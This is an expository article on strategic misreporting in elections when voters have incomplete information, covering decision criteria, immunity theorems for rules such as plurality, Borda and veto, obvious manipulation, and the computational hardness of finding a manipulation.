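Expected utility also requires probabilities. For each ballot she could cast, the voter multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. She then picks the ballot with the highest total. Suppose voter 2 votes *a*, and voter 1 votes *b* with probability *p* and *c* otherwise. If voter 3 values *c* at 2, *b* at 1 and *a* at 0, a sincere vote gives her an expected utility of 2(1 − *p*) and a vote for *b* gives her *p*. She should misreport if *p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3. If she values *b* at *v* instead of 1, the threshold becomes 2/(2 + *v*), which falls towards 1/2 as *v* approaches 2 and rises towards 1 as *v* approaches 0.

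A voter without probabilities might treat all possibilities as equally likely, a criterion associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. With *p* = 1/2, the sincere vote is worth 1 and the misreport 1/2. The criterion's weakness is that its answer can depend on how she counts the possibilities. Suppose voter 3 has narrowed voter 1's ranking down to *bac*, *bca* or *cab*. The probability that voter 1 votes *b* is 2/3 if she counts rankings and 1/2 if she counts first choices. If she values *b* at 1.5, the threshold is about 0.57, so she should misreport if she counts rankings and vote sincerely if she counts first choices.

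This example also shows that, with equal probabilities, the absence of dominating manipulations is not sufficient for an equilibrium, contrary to a footnote in Bakhtiari and colleagues. Voter 3 can prefer to misreport on average even when no manipulation dominates. The condition is still necessary, because a dominating manipulation always raises the average.

The last point also holds for unequal probabilities, which is why the dominance test doesn't require probabilities. A misreport is a dominating manipulation exactly when it has a higher expected utility than the sincere ballot under every distribution that gives each profile in *E* a positive probability. If the misreport is never worse and sometimes better, its expected utility is higher under any such distribution. If it is worse at some profile, the sincere ballot has the higher expected utility under a distribution that puts nearly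 all the weight on that profile.

Holliday and Pacuit define a test that uses probabilities without utilities. They apply it to uncertainty about the voting rule, but it can also be applied to uncertainty about ballots. Under this test, a voter misreports if doing so is more likely to improve the result than to worsen it. If voter 1 votes *b* with probability 0.6 and *c* with probability 0.4, voter 3 should therefore misreport by voting *b*. But if she values the outcomes at 2, 1 and 0 and maximizes expected utility, she should vote sincerely, because the sincere vote is worth 0.8 and the misreport 0.6. The tests disagree because she stands to lose twice as much as she stands to gain, and the first test doesn't take those amounts into account.

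### Which test suits which voter

The table shows what each test requires and whether it favours a vote for *b* in each of the three states of knowledge. Tests that need values use 2, 1 and 0. The probability that voter 1 votes *b* and voter 2 votes *a*, the only profile in which the misreport helps, is *p*.

| Test | Utilities | Probabilities | Voter 1: *a* or *b*; voter 2: *a* | Voter 1: *b* or *c*; voter 2: *a* | Voter 1: *b*; voter 2: *a* or *c* |
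|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De re knowledge | no | no | no | no | no |
| Dominating manipulation | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Worst case | no | no | tie | tie | yes |
| Minimax regret | yes | no | yes | no | tie |
| Equal probabilities | yes | assumed equal | yes | no | tie |
| More likely to help than harm | no | yes | if *p* > 0 | if *p* > 1/2 | if *p* > 1/2 |
| Expected utility | yes | yes | if *p* > 0 | if *p* > 2/3 | if *p* > 1/2 |

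Requiring de re knowledge makes sense when misreporting itself could harm the voter. In Holliday and Pacuit's example of a hiring committee, members who know each other's preferences from discussion may lose goodwill by submitting an insincere ranking, so they submit one only if they are sure it will get them a better result.

The dominance test suits a voter who is willing to misreport but not to risk a worse result than an honest vote would give her. Meir (2014), in *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty*, links this attitude to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The worst-case test suits a voter who wants the best available guarantee and will give up a chance of her favourite winning to get it. Conitzer and colleagues use "risk-averse" for the dominance test, Bakhtiari and colleagues for the worst-case test, and Meir for minimax regret, so a result about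 "risk-averse voters" may concern any of the three.

The choice affects what one can conclude from a proof that a rule is immune. Conitzer and colleagues write that a risk-averse voter without a dominating manipulation "might have little incentive to vote strategically". But a voter who wants a guarantee of *b* has such an incentive when voter 1 votes *b* and voter 2 may vote *a* or *c*. A voter willing to gamble may have one too. If voter 3 is 99 percent sure that voter 1 will vote *b* and not *c*, her expected utility is 0.99 from the misreport and 0.02 from the sincere vote. She still has no dominating manipulation, because one remote possibility is enough to block dominance. In the Borda election, if voter 1 values her candidates at 3, 2, 1 and 0, sincere voting maximises her expected utility only if the probability of *P* lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Immunity rules out misreports that carry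 no risk, but voters may still have good reason to try a risky one.

One reply is to leave remote possibilities out of the information set. Meir considers a plurality poll that gives *a* 45 percent, *b* 40 percent and *c* 15 percent, and a voter who ranks *c*, *b*, *a*. If she rules nothing out, she must allow for a tie between *c* and *a*, so she has no dominating manipulation. In Meir's model she considers only results in which each candidate's score is within a factor of 1 + *r* of the published one, where *r* measures her uncertainty. She also acts as if her vote would decide any tie. If *r* is below about 0.06, only *a* can win and her vote makes no difference. Between about 0.06 and 0.73, *a* and *b* can win but *c* cannot, so voting *b* dominates voting *c*. Above about 0.73, *c* can win too, and she stays with *c*. The model explains ordinary tactical voting without exact probabilities.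 But the voter no longer relies on knowledge as the earlier definitions require, because the true result may fall outside the range she considers, and then the misreport can hurt her.

In Meir's model, dominance and minimax regret agree for a voter who starts from her sincere vote, and only her ranking of the candidates matters, not how strongly she prefers one to another. The two criteria can disagree once she has moved to another candidate. In an example from the lecture notes *Manipulation and Strategic Voting* (Meir, 2016), a voter supports the third-best of five candidates who might win. Switching to the best of the five minimises her maximum regret, but it is not a dominating move, because the third-best candidate might need her vote to avoid losing to a worse one.

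Expected utility is the standard criterion in economics, and Bayesian incentive compatibility, a probabilistic counterpart of strategy-proofness, builds on it. Expected utility also requires the most information from the voter. Meir notes that a ballot's expected utility is undefined for a voter who has only a ranking, whatever probabilities she assigns. Bakhtiari and colleagues do not use the criterion because their model contains neither utilities nor probabilities. Meir also objects that people often ignore probabilities even when told them. The evidence for the alternatives is also limited. Some voting experiments fit regret minimisation, but Meir cautions that they studied whether people vote, not whom they vote for.

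## Which voting rules resist misreporting at each level of information

With three or more candidates, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that none of the familiar voting rules is immune to misreporting if voters know how everyone else will vote. Nearly all of these rules are immune if voters know nothing about the other votes. The rules differ in how much a voter has to learn before some misreport could help them and could not hurt them.

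Under *k*-approval, each ballot gives one point to each of its top *k* candidates, so plurality is 1-approval. Under veto, also called antiplurality or negative plurality, each ballot gives one point to every candidate except the one ranked last, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. Maximin scores a candidate by the number of voters who support her in her worst pairwise contest.

The table lists the main theorems for *n* voters, *m* ≥ 3 candidates and a fixed tie-breaking order. "Open" means that at least one profile gives some voter a dominating manipulation. The winner and the scores come from a poll that includes the voter's own sincere ballot.

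| Rule | No information | Majority graph | Winner | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | immune if *n* ≥ 2*m* − 2 | immune if *n* ≥ 10 | open if *n* ≥ 4 | open |
| *k*-approval, 2 ≤ *k* ≤ *m* − 2 | immune if *n* ≥ 2*m* − 2 | immune if *n* is large enough | open | open |
| Veto | immune if *n* ≥ 2*m* − 2 | not covered | immune if *n* ≥ 2*m* − 2 | open |
| Borda | immune | open | open if *n* ≥ 4 | open |
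| Copeland | immune if *n* ≥ 3 | open | open | open |
| Maximin | immune if *n* ≥ 3 | open if *n* is even | open | open |

### No information

Conitzer and colleagues proved that a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no dominating manipulation under Borda, under any Condorcet-consistent rule (one that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one), or under any positional scoring rule with at least 6(*m* − 2) other voters.

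One proves such a theorem by finding, for each misreport, a profile in which it backfires. Any misreport puts some candidate *y* above a candidate *x* whom the voter prefers. Suppose the number of voters is odd and at least three. Let half of the other voters rank *x* first and *y* second, and let the rest rank *y* first and *x* second. Both *x* and *y* then beat every other candidate, and the voter's ballot breaks the tie between them, so *x* is the Condorcet winner if she is sincere and *y* is if she misreports. She cannot rule this profile out, so the misreport is not safe.

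The argument fails for an even number of voters, because a single ballot can then create or break a tie but cannot turn a defeat into a victory. Reijngoud and Endriss showed that the theorem on Condorcet-consistent rules also fails in this case. In their counterexample, which has four voters and three candidates, the rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate at the bottom of voter 1's ballot. If voter 1 ranks *a*, *b*, *c* but submits *a*, *c*, *b*, the rule elects *b* instead of *c* whenever *a* and *b* tie with two supporters each and both beat *c*. The misreport never hurts her, so she should submit it even if she knows nothing about the other ballots.

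Nobody would adopt such a rule, and Reijngoud and Endriss corrected the theorem by slightly strengthening its condition. A weak Condorcet winner is a candidate who loses no pairwise contest but may tie some. With three or more voters, a rule is immune if it selects exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any and a fixed order breaks ties. Maximin meets this condition. Copeland's rule does not, but the profiles in the corrected proof make every misreport backfire under Copeland as well.

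For scoring rules, the half-and-half profile gives *x* and *y* equal points before the last ballot. But a third candidate might overtake both, so enough voters must rank each of the remaining *m* − 2 candidates last. Reijngoud and Endriss counted these last places more carefully and reduced the required number of voters to *n* ≥ 2*m* − 2. With five candidates, this requires eight voters in total, instead of the nineteen in the original theorem.

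Some lower limit is necessary. Consider veto with two voters, four candidates and the tie-breaking order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. One voter ranks *b*, *c*, *a*, *d* and considers putting *a* last instead of *d*:

| The other voter's last place | Winner if she puts *d* last | Winner if she puts *a* last |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *b* |
| *b* | *a* | *c* |
| *c* | *a* | *b* |
| *d* | *a* | *b* |

The misreport never hurts the voter and usually helps her. Two voters cannot give last places to all of *a*, *b* and *c*, so *d*, her worst candidate, cannot win and a vote against *d* has no effect. In a larger electorate *d* might win, so she would have to keep voting against *d*.

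### Knowing who is winning

Once a voter learns that *w* is winning with her own ballot included, she can swap two neighbouring candidates whom she ranks above *w*. Under most rules the swap can help only the candidate who moves up, so the winner is either still *w* or this candidate, whom she prefers to *w*. The swap is therefore safe, and it is a dominating manipulation if it changes the winner in at least one profile she considers possible.

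Several theorems use this idea. Reijngoud and Endriss proved that, with at least three candidates and four voters, every positional scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second is open to manipulation. The four-voter minimum is not tight for plurality, since a voter who knows the winner can have a dominating manipulation in the three-voter election. Endriss and colleagues showed that Copeland, maximin and *k*-approval for *k* ≤ *m* − 2 are also open to manipulation. Under *k*-approval, the voter swaps the candidates in positions *k* and *k* + 1, which moves one point from the former to the latter. Under Copeland and maximin, she swaps her top two.

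Veto is an exception because swapping two candidates ranked above the winner does not change who is last, so it has no effect. To change anything, the voter must stop voting against her worst candidate, who may then win. Reijngoud and Endriss proved that a voter who knows only the winner can never rule this out when there are *n* ≥ 2*m* − 2 voters. In the easy case of the proof, her worst candidate is already winning, so she is already voting against the winner and can do nothing more.

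### Knowing the majority graph

Rules differ in how well they resist misreporting when a voter knows the majority graph, which shows who beats whom in pairwise contests. Copeland is open to misreporting because the voter can work out the Copeland winner from the graph and then make the same swap as before.

Borda is open to misreporting for another reason. A candidate who loses every pairwise contest never wins under Borda, so if the graph shows that a voter's favourite is such a candidate, she can safely swap her favourite with her second choice. Endriss and colleagues constructed a profile in which the extra point this gives her second choice makes that candidate win.

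Ties in the majority graph can reveal the exact counts, which can help a voter misreport successfully under maximin. Reijngoud and Endriss proved that maximin is open to misreporting for every even number of voters, and four are enough to show how. Suppose one voter ranks *b*, *a*, *c*, and the other ballots are *bac*, *cab* and *cab*. Every contest ends 2–2, and *a* wins on the tie-breaking order *a*, *b*, *c*. If the first voter submits *b*, *c*, *a* instead, *c* beats *a* by 3–1, and *b*, her favourite, wins the remaining tie with *c*. The original graph has no arrows, so she can infer that every count is 2–2 and knows that this ballot will succeed. Endriss and colleagues showed that maximin is immune at profiles without a weak Condorcet winner, though their proof constructs the profiles in which misreporting would harm the voter only for even numbers of voters.

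Plurality and *k*-approval with *k* ≤ *m* − 2 resist misreporting in large electorates when voters know only the majority graph. Reijngoud and Endriss proved this for plurality with ten or more voters, since the graph then contains too little information about who is winning. Endriss and colleagues extended the result to *k*-approval without giving an explicit minimum number of voters. They start from a small set of ballots that produces the published graph, then add ballots whose pairwise comparisons cancel out, until the voter's favourite is barely ahead of her worst candidate.

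### How scores bring back the reason to misreport

An eleven-voter plurality election shows the difference between the graph and the scores. One voter ranks *c*, *b*, *a* and considers voting for *b*. Ties go to *a*, then *b*, then *c*. Here are two possibilities for the other ten ballots:

| The other ten ballots | First places for *a*, *b*, *c* if she votes *c* | Winner if she votes *c* | Winner if she votes *b* |
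|---|---|---|---|
| 5 *abc*, 5 *bac* | 5, 5, 1 | *a* | *b* |
| 4 *abc*, 2 *bac*, 4 *cba* | 4, 2, 5 | *c* | *a* |

Suppose the first row is the truth. Both rows have the same majority graph, in which *b* beats *a* and *c*, and *a* beats *c*. A voter who knows only the graph therefore cannot rule out the second row, where voting for *b* changes the winner from her favourite to her least favourite. Knowing only who wins on the other ten ballots does not help her either, since *a* wins in both rows. If a poll publishes the scores 5, 5 and 1, she can rule out the second row, and she also knows that voting for *b* will elect *b*. If the poll named only the winner with her own ballot included, she could still rule out the second row, but she would not know whether her vote could change the result.

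Reijngoud and Endriss used this observation to generalise the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a poll report lets each voter compute the winner for every ballot she might cast, then every resolute rule for three or more candidates is open to manipulation, provided that every candidate can win and there is no dictator. By the original theorem, there is a profile in which some voter gains by misreporting. Because the report fixes the winner for each of her possible ballots, the same misreport helps her in every profile that fits the report. She therefore has de re knowledge of manipulation, which is a stronger result than the generalised theorem states.

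The generalisation covers every positional scoring rule, including veto, when a poll publishes scores. Suppose there are seven voters, the tie-breaking order is *a*, *b*, *c*, and one voter ranks *b*, *a*, *c*. If *a*, *b* and *c* have 1, 1 and 5 last places, *a* wins. By putting *a* last, she changes the counts to 2, 1 and 4 and elects *b*. If she knew only that *a* was winning, she could not rule out counts of 2, 3 and 2. The same misreport would change those to 3, 3 and 1 and elect *c*, her last choice.

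### Exact counts in pairwise contests

The weighted majority graph adds the margins, so a voter can work out how many of the others prefer one candidate to another for every pair. Borda, Copeland and maximin winners depend only on these counts, so the generalised theorem applies to them. Plurality winners depend on more than the counts, but Gori proved a result that covers plurality too. With three or more candidates, a voter who knows all the pairwise counts can sometimes safely misreport under any resolute rule that is anonymous and Pareto optimal. A rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike, and Pareto optimal if it never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same other one. Plurality with ten or more voters is therefore immune when the poll shows only who wins each pairwise contest, but not when it also shows the margins. In the eleven-voter election, the voter can tell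 from the counts that all ten others prefer both *a* and *b* to *c*, so *c* cannot win.

Gori also worked through an example for the alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the next choice. One of five voters ranks *a*, *b*, *c*. She knows that, of the other four, one prefers *a* to *b*, one prefers *a* to *c*, and two prefer *b* to *c*. Apart from who submitted which ballot, three possibilities remain:

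| The other four ballots | Winner if she submits *abc* | Winner if she submits *bca* |
|---|---|---|
| *acb*, *bca*, *bca*, *cba* | *b* | *b* |
| *abc*, *bca*, *cba*, *cba* | *c* | *b* |
| *bac*, *bca*, *cab*, *cba* | *b* | *b* |

The ballot *bca* never gives her a worse result, and in the second row it stops her last choice from winning. Even approximate counts can be enough. If she knows only that three or four of the others prefer *a* to *b*, at most one prefers *a* to *c*, and one or two prefer *b* to *c*, then *bca* is again a dominating manipulation.

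In 1987, Nurmi ranked plurality as the rule most vulnerable to misreporting, because a voter needs to know only how first places are distributed. He wrote that misreporting under the alternative vote typically requires knowing the entire profile, but Gori's example shows that it sometimes requires much less. Nurmi's judgment may still hold for most profiles, since Gori's theorem establishes only that there is a profile for which less information is enough.

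The theorem fails without anonymity, the requirement that a rule treat all voters alike. In the published version, Gori showed that some Pareto optimal rules without a dictator are immune to misreporting by a voter who knows the pairwise counts, but with three or more candidates none of these rules is anonymous. With three candidates, if groups of voters with the same information can coordinate, only dictatorships are both Pareto optimal and immune. Gori (2022), *Corrigendum to "Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information"*, replaces an incorrect lemma in the published paper and discusses the consequences for its other results.

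### Rules that allow ties

A fixed tie-breaking order favours some candidates and affects who can manipulate. Berzi and colleagues studied Borda, plurality and veto without one, so that each rule can return several winners. They compare sets of winners by Kelly's criterion, which requires each member of the better set to be at least as good as each member of the other. If a voter prefers *x* to *y*, a win for *x* alone is better than a tie between them, and the tie is better than a win for *y* alone. Two different sets that share more than one member are never comparable.

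A misreport is not a dominating manipulation if there is even one situation in the voter's information set where she cannot compare the two sets. With two candidates, all three rules are strategy-proof. With three or more, Berzi and colleagues obtained these results, where a voter with partial information knows only the set of winners with her own ballot included:

| Rule | Candidates and voters | Full information | Set of winners |
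|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | *m* ≥ 3 | open | open |
| Plurality | *m* ≥ 3, *n* = 2 or 3 | immune | immune |
| Plurality | *m* ≥ 3, *n* ≥ 4 | open | open |
| Veto | *m* = 3, *n* − 1 divisible by 3 | open | immune |
| Veto | *m* = 3, *n* − 1 not divisible by 3 | open | open |
| Veto | *m* ≥ 4, *n* < *m* − 1 | immune | immune |
| Veto | *m* ≥ 4, *n* ≥ *m* − 1 | open | immune |

The divisibility condition comes from counting last places. Suppose a voter ranks *x*, *y*, *z* and learns that *x* and *y* are tied under veto. They have the same number of last places, say *L*, and *z* has the remaining *n* − 2*L*, which is more than *L*. If the voter puts *y* last instead of *z*, *x* wins alone provided *z* still has more than *L* last places. This fails only if *z* had exactly *L* + 1, which means *n* = 3*L* + 1. The voter can therefore misreport safely unless *n* − 1 is a multiple of 3, in which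 case she might turn a tie between *x* and *y* into one between *x* and *z*.

With four or more candidates, veto's immunity depends heavily on Kelly's criterion. Suppose a voter ranks *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* in an election with six voters, and the first three candidates are tied. By voting against *y* she can reduce the tie to *w* and *x*. Kelly's criterion does not compare these two sets of winners, because they share two members. Berzi and colleagues also consider a criterion named after Peter Fishburn, which ignores some comparisons between shared members and counts the smaller tie as better. Under this criterion, a voter who knows the set of winners can safely misreport whenever *m* does not divide *n* − 1. The theorem that veto is immune therefore assumes that voters will pass up a change many people would welcome.

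The positive results for veto do not extend to scoring rules that give more points for first place than for second. Berzi and colleagues proved that, with at least three candidates and four voters, a voter who knows the set of winners can sometimes gain by misreporting under any of these rules, as Reijngoud and Endriss had found for fixed tie-breaking. A revised version of the paper, *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025), adds an analysis of Copeland's rule.

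Under full information, Condorcet-consistent rules can also be manipulated, at least if voters may be indifferent between candidates. In *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, Brandt (2010) proved that, with such voters and more than two candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule can be manipulated in Kelly's sense. The proof uses a symmetric profile with three voters for each candidate.

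### Obvious manipulation

Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a different test in 2020, for voters who cannot work through every combination of other ballots. Such a voter knows only which winners each of her ballots could produce. A misreport is an *obvious manipulation* if she prefers its best possible winner to her sincere ballot's best, or its worst possible winner to her sincere ballot's worst.

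The two-voter veto election contains an obvious manipulation. If the voter with ranking *b*, *c*, *a*, *d* truthfully puts *d* last, the winner will be *a* or *b*. If she puts *a* last instead, the winner will be *b* or *c*, so her worst possible winner improves from *a* to *c*.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) discusses which rules avoid the problem. A rule satisfies the majority criterion if it elects any candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first. With three or more voters, no single voter has an obvious manipulation under such a rule. The other voters form a majority and can elect anyone, so any candidate could win whichever ballot she casts, and her best and worst cases are the same for every ballot. Plurality, the alternative vote and every Condorcet-consistent rule satisfy the criterion.

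A rule that avoids obvious manipulations can still fail the dominance test. The four-voter rule that Reijngoud and Endriss used as a counterexample is Condorcet-consistent, so no single voter has an obvious manipulation. Yet voter 1 has a dominating manipulation even with no information about the other ballots. She can find it only by comparing her ballots profile by profile, which voters in Troyan and Morrill's model cannot do. Conversely, an obvious manipulation may hurt the voter in some profiles, because the definition compares only the best and worst possible outcomes.

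Arribillaga and colleagues also restate a known result about rules that depend only on voters' first choices. Such a rule has no obvious manipulation by a single voter exactly when every voter who can prevent a candidate from winning does so with any ballot that ranks someone else first. One example is the rule that elects a candidate if all voters rank that candidate first, and otherwise keeps a fixed status quo. Under this rule, a voter who does not rank a candidate first always prevents that candidate from winning, unless the candidate is the status quo.

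The main results of Arribillaga and colleagues concern groups whose members know each other's preferences and can choose their ballots together, but know nothing about how outsiders will vote. A joint misreport is obvious in either of two cases. In the first, sincere voting could produce a winner that every member considers worse than any winner the misreport could produce. In the second, the misreport could produce a winner that every member considers better than any winner sincere voting could produce.

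With three or more candidates, a rule that depends only on voters' first choices avoids obvious group manipulation only if it is dictatorial. Under the status quo rule, for example, all voters may prefer *a* to the status quo but have different favourites. If they vote truthfully, the status quo wins, but they can all gain by acting as a group and putting *a* first, which elects *a*.

Rules that satisfy the majority criterion also fail the group test when there are at least three voters and three candidates, except with exactly four voters and three candidates. Three voters with the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* illustrate the problem. If *a* wins, voters 2 and 3 both prefer *c*, and they can guarantee that *c* wins by both ranking it first. Sincere voting leaves *a* possible, so the misreport improves the worst case for both. If *b* or *c* wins, another pair can do the same. For larger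 electorates, the proof replaces the three voters with three blocks, any two of which form a majority. Four voters cannot form such blocks, because at least two blocks would be single voters, together only half the electorate. With four or more candidates, a longer cycle proves the result for four voters too.

With four voters and three candidates, scoring rules that give 1, *t* and 0 points have no obvious manipulation by any group when 1/2 ≤ *t* < 2/3. Borda is the case *t* = 1/2, and in this small electorate it always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

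In larger electorates, if a rule satisfies the majority criterion, a group needs at least half of the voters to have an obvious manipulation. With 101 voters, the smallest group that has one contains exactly 51 members, however the rule treats lower preferences. With an even number of voters, the smallest group contains either half of them or one more than half, and under plurality half is enough. The impossibility theorem therefore matters mainly where a disciplined bloc controls about half of the votes.

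### Whether less information means less misreporting

In immunity theorems, a rule counts as open to manipulation even if only one profile gives a voter reason to misreport. *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?* (Veselova 2016) compares how manipulable six rules are under eight kinds of poll. This comparison requires a finer measure than open or immune, such as the share of profiles in which some voter has a dominating manipulation.

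Plurality with three voters and three candidates is small enough to count by hand. With the tie-breaking order *a*, *b*, *c*, the 216 profiles divide as follows:

| The poll publishes | Profiles in which some voter has a dominating manipulation | Of these, profiles in which one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| the winner | 60 | 36 |
| the plurality scores | 36 | 36 |
| every ballot | 36 | 36 |

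Having less information can give voters reason to misreport in more profiles. Voters who know only the winner have reason to misreport in 60 profiles, compared with 36 for fully informed voters. In the additional 24 profiles, *a* has two of the three first places and the remaining voter ranks *a* last. As in the earlier example, switching to her second choice looks worthwhile until she learns the scores.

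These figures are compatible with the comparison lemma, which implies that a positive count cannot fall to zero at a finer level of information but allows it to fall from 60 to 36. A designer who wants to exclude safe misreports altogether can therefore rely on the lemma, but one who wants to make them rare cannot assume that a less informative poll is better. In this election, a poll that names only the winner produces more misreports than one that publishes the scores, although the additional misreports do not change the outcome.

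All these counts and theorems also assume that everyone else votes sincerely. Veselova and Karabekyan, in *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, compare three assumptions about voters who have a reason to misreport after a poll. Such a voter may ignore that others also have a reason to misreport, expect all of them to do so, or expect only some of them to do so.

The assumption matters in 12 of the 36 profiles in which a fully informed voter can manipulate. In these, one voter ranks *a* first, another ranks *b*, *c*, *a*, and the third ranks *c*, *b*, *a*. Sincere voting elects *a*. The second voter could elect *c* by voting for *c*, and the third could elect *b* by voting for *b*. If both switch, each candidate still has one first place and *a* wins. If one of them expects the other to switch, she should vote sincerely, because her favourite then wins. But if both reason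 this way, both vote sincerely and *a* wins.

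## Secrecy and computational difficulty as protection against misreporting

An organiser who wants sincere ballots can try to hide information about how others vote, since voters who know nothing about the other ballots cannot misreport safely under most familiar rules. She can also choose a rule under which useful misreports exist but are too hard to find. Hiding information can also make them harder to find.

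### Easy and hard computations

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed the computational defence in 1989. Computer scientists call a problem easy if a fast algorithm solves it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

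Computational difficulty usually gives no protection against a single voter who knows all the other ballots. Elkind and Erdélyi (2012), in *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, describe the algorithm that Bartholdi and his coauthors found. A voter who wants *p* to win puts *p* first. She then fills the other positions from the top down, each time choosing any candidate who would still score less than *p* in that position. If she gets stuck, no ballot can make *p* the sole winner. The method works for Copeland, maximin and every positional scoring rule, but not for the alternative vote, where a candidate's result depends on the order in which others are eliminated. Under that rule, the manipulation problem is NP-hard.

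### How a few missing comparisons make Borda hard

Conitzer and colleagues asked what happens if the voter knows only a partial ranking for each of the others. Their results concern the problem of deciding whether she has a dominating manipulation:

| Rules | All other ballots known | A few comparisons missing from each ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative vote, ranked pairs | hard | hard |
| Borda, Copeland, maximin, voting trees | easy | hard |
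| Plurality, veto | easy | easy |

Ranked pairs accepts majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. A voting tree is a knockout tournament of majority contests. For Borda and maximin, the problem is NP-hard even if each ballot has at most four unknown comparisons.

The proof for Borda uses an NP-hard puzzle, exact cover by 3-sets. The puzzle is to decide, given some items and a list of three-item sets, whether one can choose sets from the list so that every item appears in exactly one chosen set. Conitzer and colleagues turn each puzzle into an election in which a certain misreport is a dominating manipulation exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether a misreport is a dominating manipulation would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

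The election has one candidate for each item and three others, *w*, *c* and *d*. The voter ranks *w*, *c*, *d* and then the items, and considers swapping *c* and *d*. For each set on the list, one ballot ranks the set's three members above *d*, and *d* above everyone else except *w*. The voter does not know where *w* ranks relative to these four candidates, so *w* can occupy any of five positions. She knows all the other ballots in full. If *w* is at the top of every uncertain ballot, *w* leads *c* by 4*q*/3 points and *c* leads each item by one point. Candidate *d* is too far behind to win, and ties go to *c*, then *w*, then the items.

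For *c* to win, *w* must lose at least 4*q*/3 points. Each point that *w* loses goes to a candidate who moves above *w*. An item can gain only one point without overtaking *c*, so the items can take at most *q* points, and *d* must take the other *q*/3. But *d* gains a point only on a ballot where *w* also falls below all three members of the set. This must therefore happen on *q*/3 ballots, and no item can appear in the sets of two of these ballots, so the sets form an exact cover.

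With six items, for example, *w* leads *c* by eight points. If the list contains {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, *w* can fall below four candidates on both ballots. Then *c*, *w* and all six items tie, and *c* wins. If the list contains only {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 1}, *w* can still lose eight points on two ballots, but any two of these sets share an item, which gains two points and beats *c*.

When *c* would otherwise win, the misreport takes one point from *c*, and *w*, the voter's favourite, wins the remaining tie. In every other case the misreport changes nothing. To find out whether it can ever help, the voter must solve the puzzle, and even a list of 30 sets allows 5³⁰ combinations of ballots, or about 9 × 10²⁰.

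However, the difficulty does not protect this election, because the misreport never hurts the voter, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. She can submit it without knowing whether it will make a difference.

Under plurality, a voter can still quickly check whether a misreport could ever help her and whether it could ever hurt her, because only first places matter. To test whether a set of scores is possible, she assigns each ballot to a candidate who could be at the top of it, with limits on how many ballots each candidate receives. Standard network-flow algorithms solve this quickly. Veto works similarly, with last places instead of first. Conitzer and colleagues therefore warn that leaking even some of the voters' preferences may invite misreporting under these two rules.

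### Aiming for one particular winner

Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018), in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, also give the manipulator partial rankings, but assume that she wants one particular candidate to win. They distinguish three problems:

- *Weak manipulation*: is there a ballot that elects the candidate in at least one completion of the partial rankings?
- *Strong manipulation*: is there a ballot that elects the candidate in every completion?
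- *Opportunistic manipulation*: is there a ballot that elects the candidate in every completion where some ballot could do so?

The earlier three-voter plurality election shows how they differ. Suppose voter 3 knows that voter 2 votes *a* and that voter 1 votes *a* or *b*. If she wants *a* to win, voting *a* is a strong manipulation. If she wants *b* to win, voting *b* works only if voter 1 also votes *b*. If voter 1 votes *a*, no ballot of hers can elect *b*, so voting *b* is a weak and an opportunistic manipulation but not a strong one. She can never elect *c*, so for *c* the answer to the first two questions is no. The answer to the third is trivially yes, because there is no completion in which she has to succeed.

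These are the results for a single manipulator:

| Rule | Weak | Opportunistic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | easy | easy |
| Fallback | hard | easy | easy |
| *k*-approval and *k*-veto for *k* ≥ 2, Bucklin, Borda, maximin | hard | hard | easy |
| Copeland | hard | hard | hard |

Under *k*-veto, each ballot counts against its last *k* candidates. Bucklin moves down the ballots one position at a time, adding up votes until some candidate has a majority. Fallback does the same with ballots that rank only the candidates a voter approves of. The result for weak manipulation under Copeland does not cover the version in which a tied contest is worth half a point.

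Strong manipulation is easy under scoring rules because the voter can check each rival separately. For each one, she assumes the completion that is best for that rival and confirms that her candidate still finishes ahead. Weak manipulation requires a single completion in which her candidate finishes ahead of every rival, and taking points from one rival may put another in the lead, as in the Borda construction.

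Dey and colleagues conclude that computational hardness remains a real obstacle to manipulation. Their table supports this for a voter who is looking for any chance of success, but much less for one who wants a guarantee, because she can usually find a suitable ballot quickly if one exists. *Distance Restricted Manipulation in Voting* (2019) concludes that she may have no such ballot, using a model in which the true ballots lie within a given distance of what the manipulator expects. Strong manipulation, which requires a ballot that guarantees success, is easy to compute for one manipulator under most rules, but when the uncertainty is large there may be many elections in which no such ballot exists. In those elections, the obstacle is her lack of information rather than the difficulty of computation.

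### What worst-case hardness leaves out

If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case quickly, assuming P ≠ NP, but most cases may still be easy. Conitzer and colleagues call computational complexity a weak barrier when the other ballots are known, because earlier research had found that computing a manipulation is often easy on average.

The hardness results also depend on a growing number of candidates. The election built from a puzzle with *q* items has *q* + 3 candidates. Three candidates can be ranked in only six ways. If all votes count equally, the result depends only on how many voters submit each ranking, so 20 other ballots allow just 53,130 combinations. A computer can check them all, using a flow algorithm to find which ones fit the voter's partial information. The hardness results therefore give little protection to a committee choosing among three applicants.

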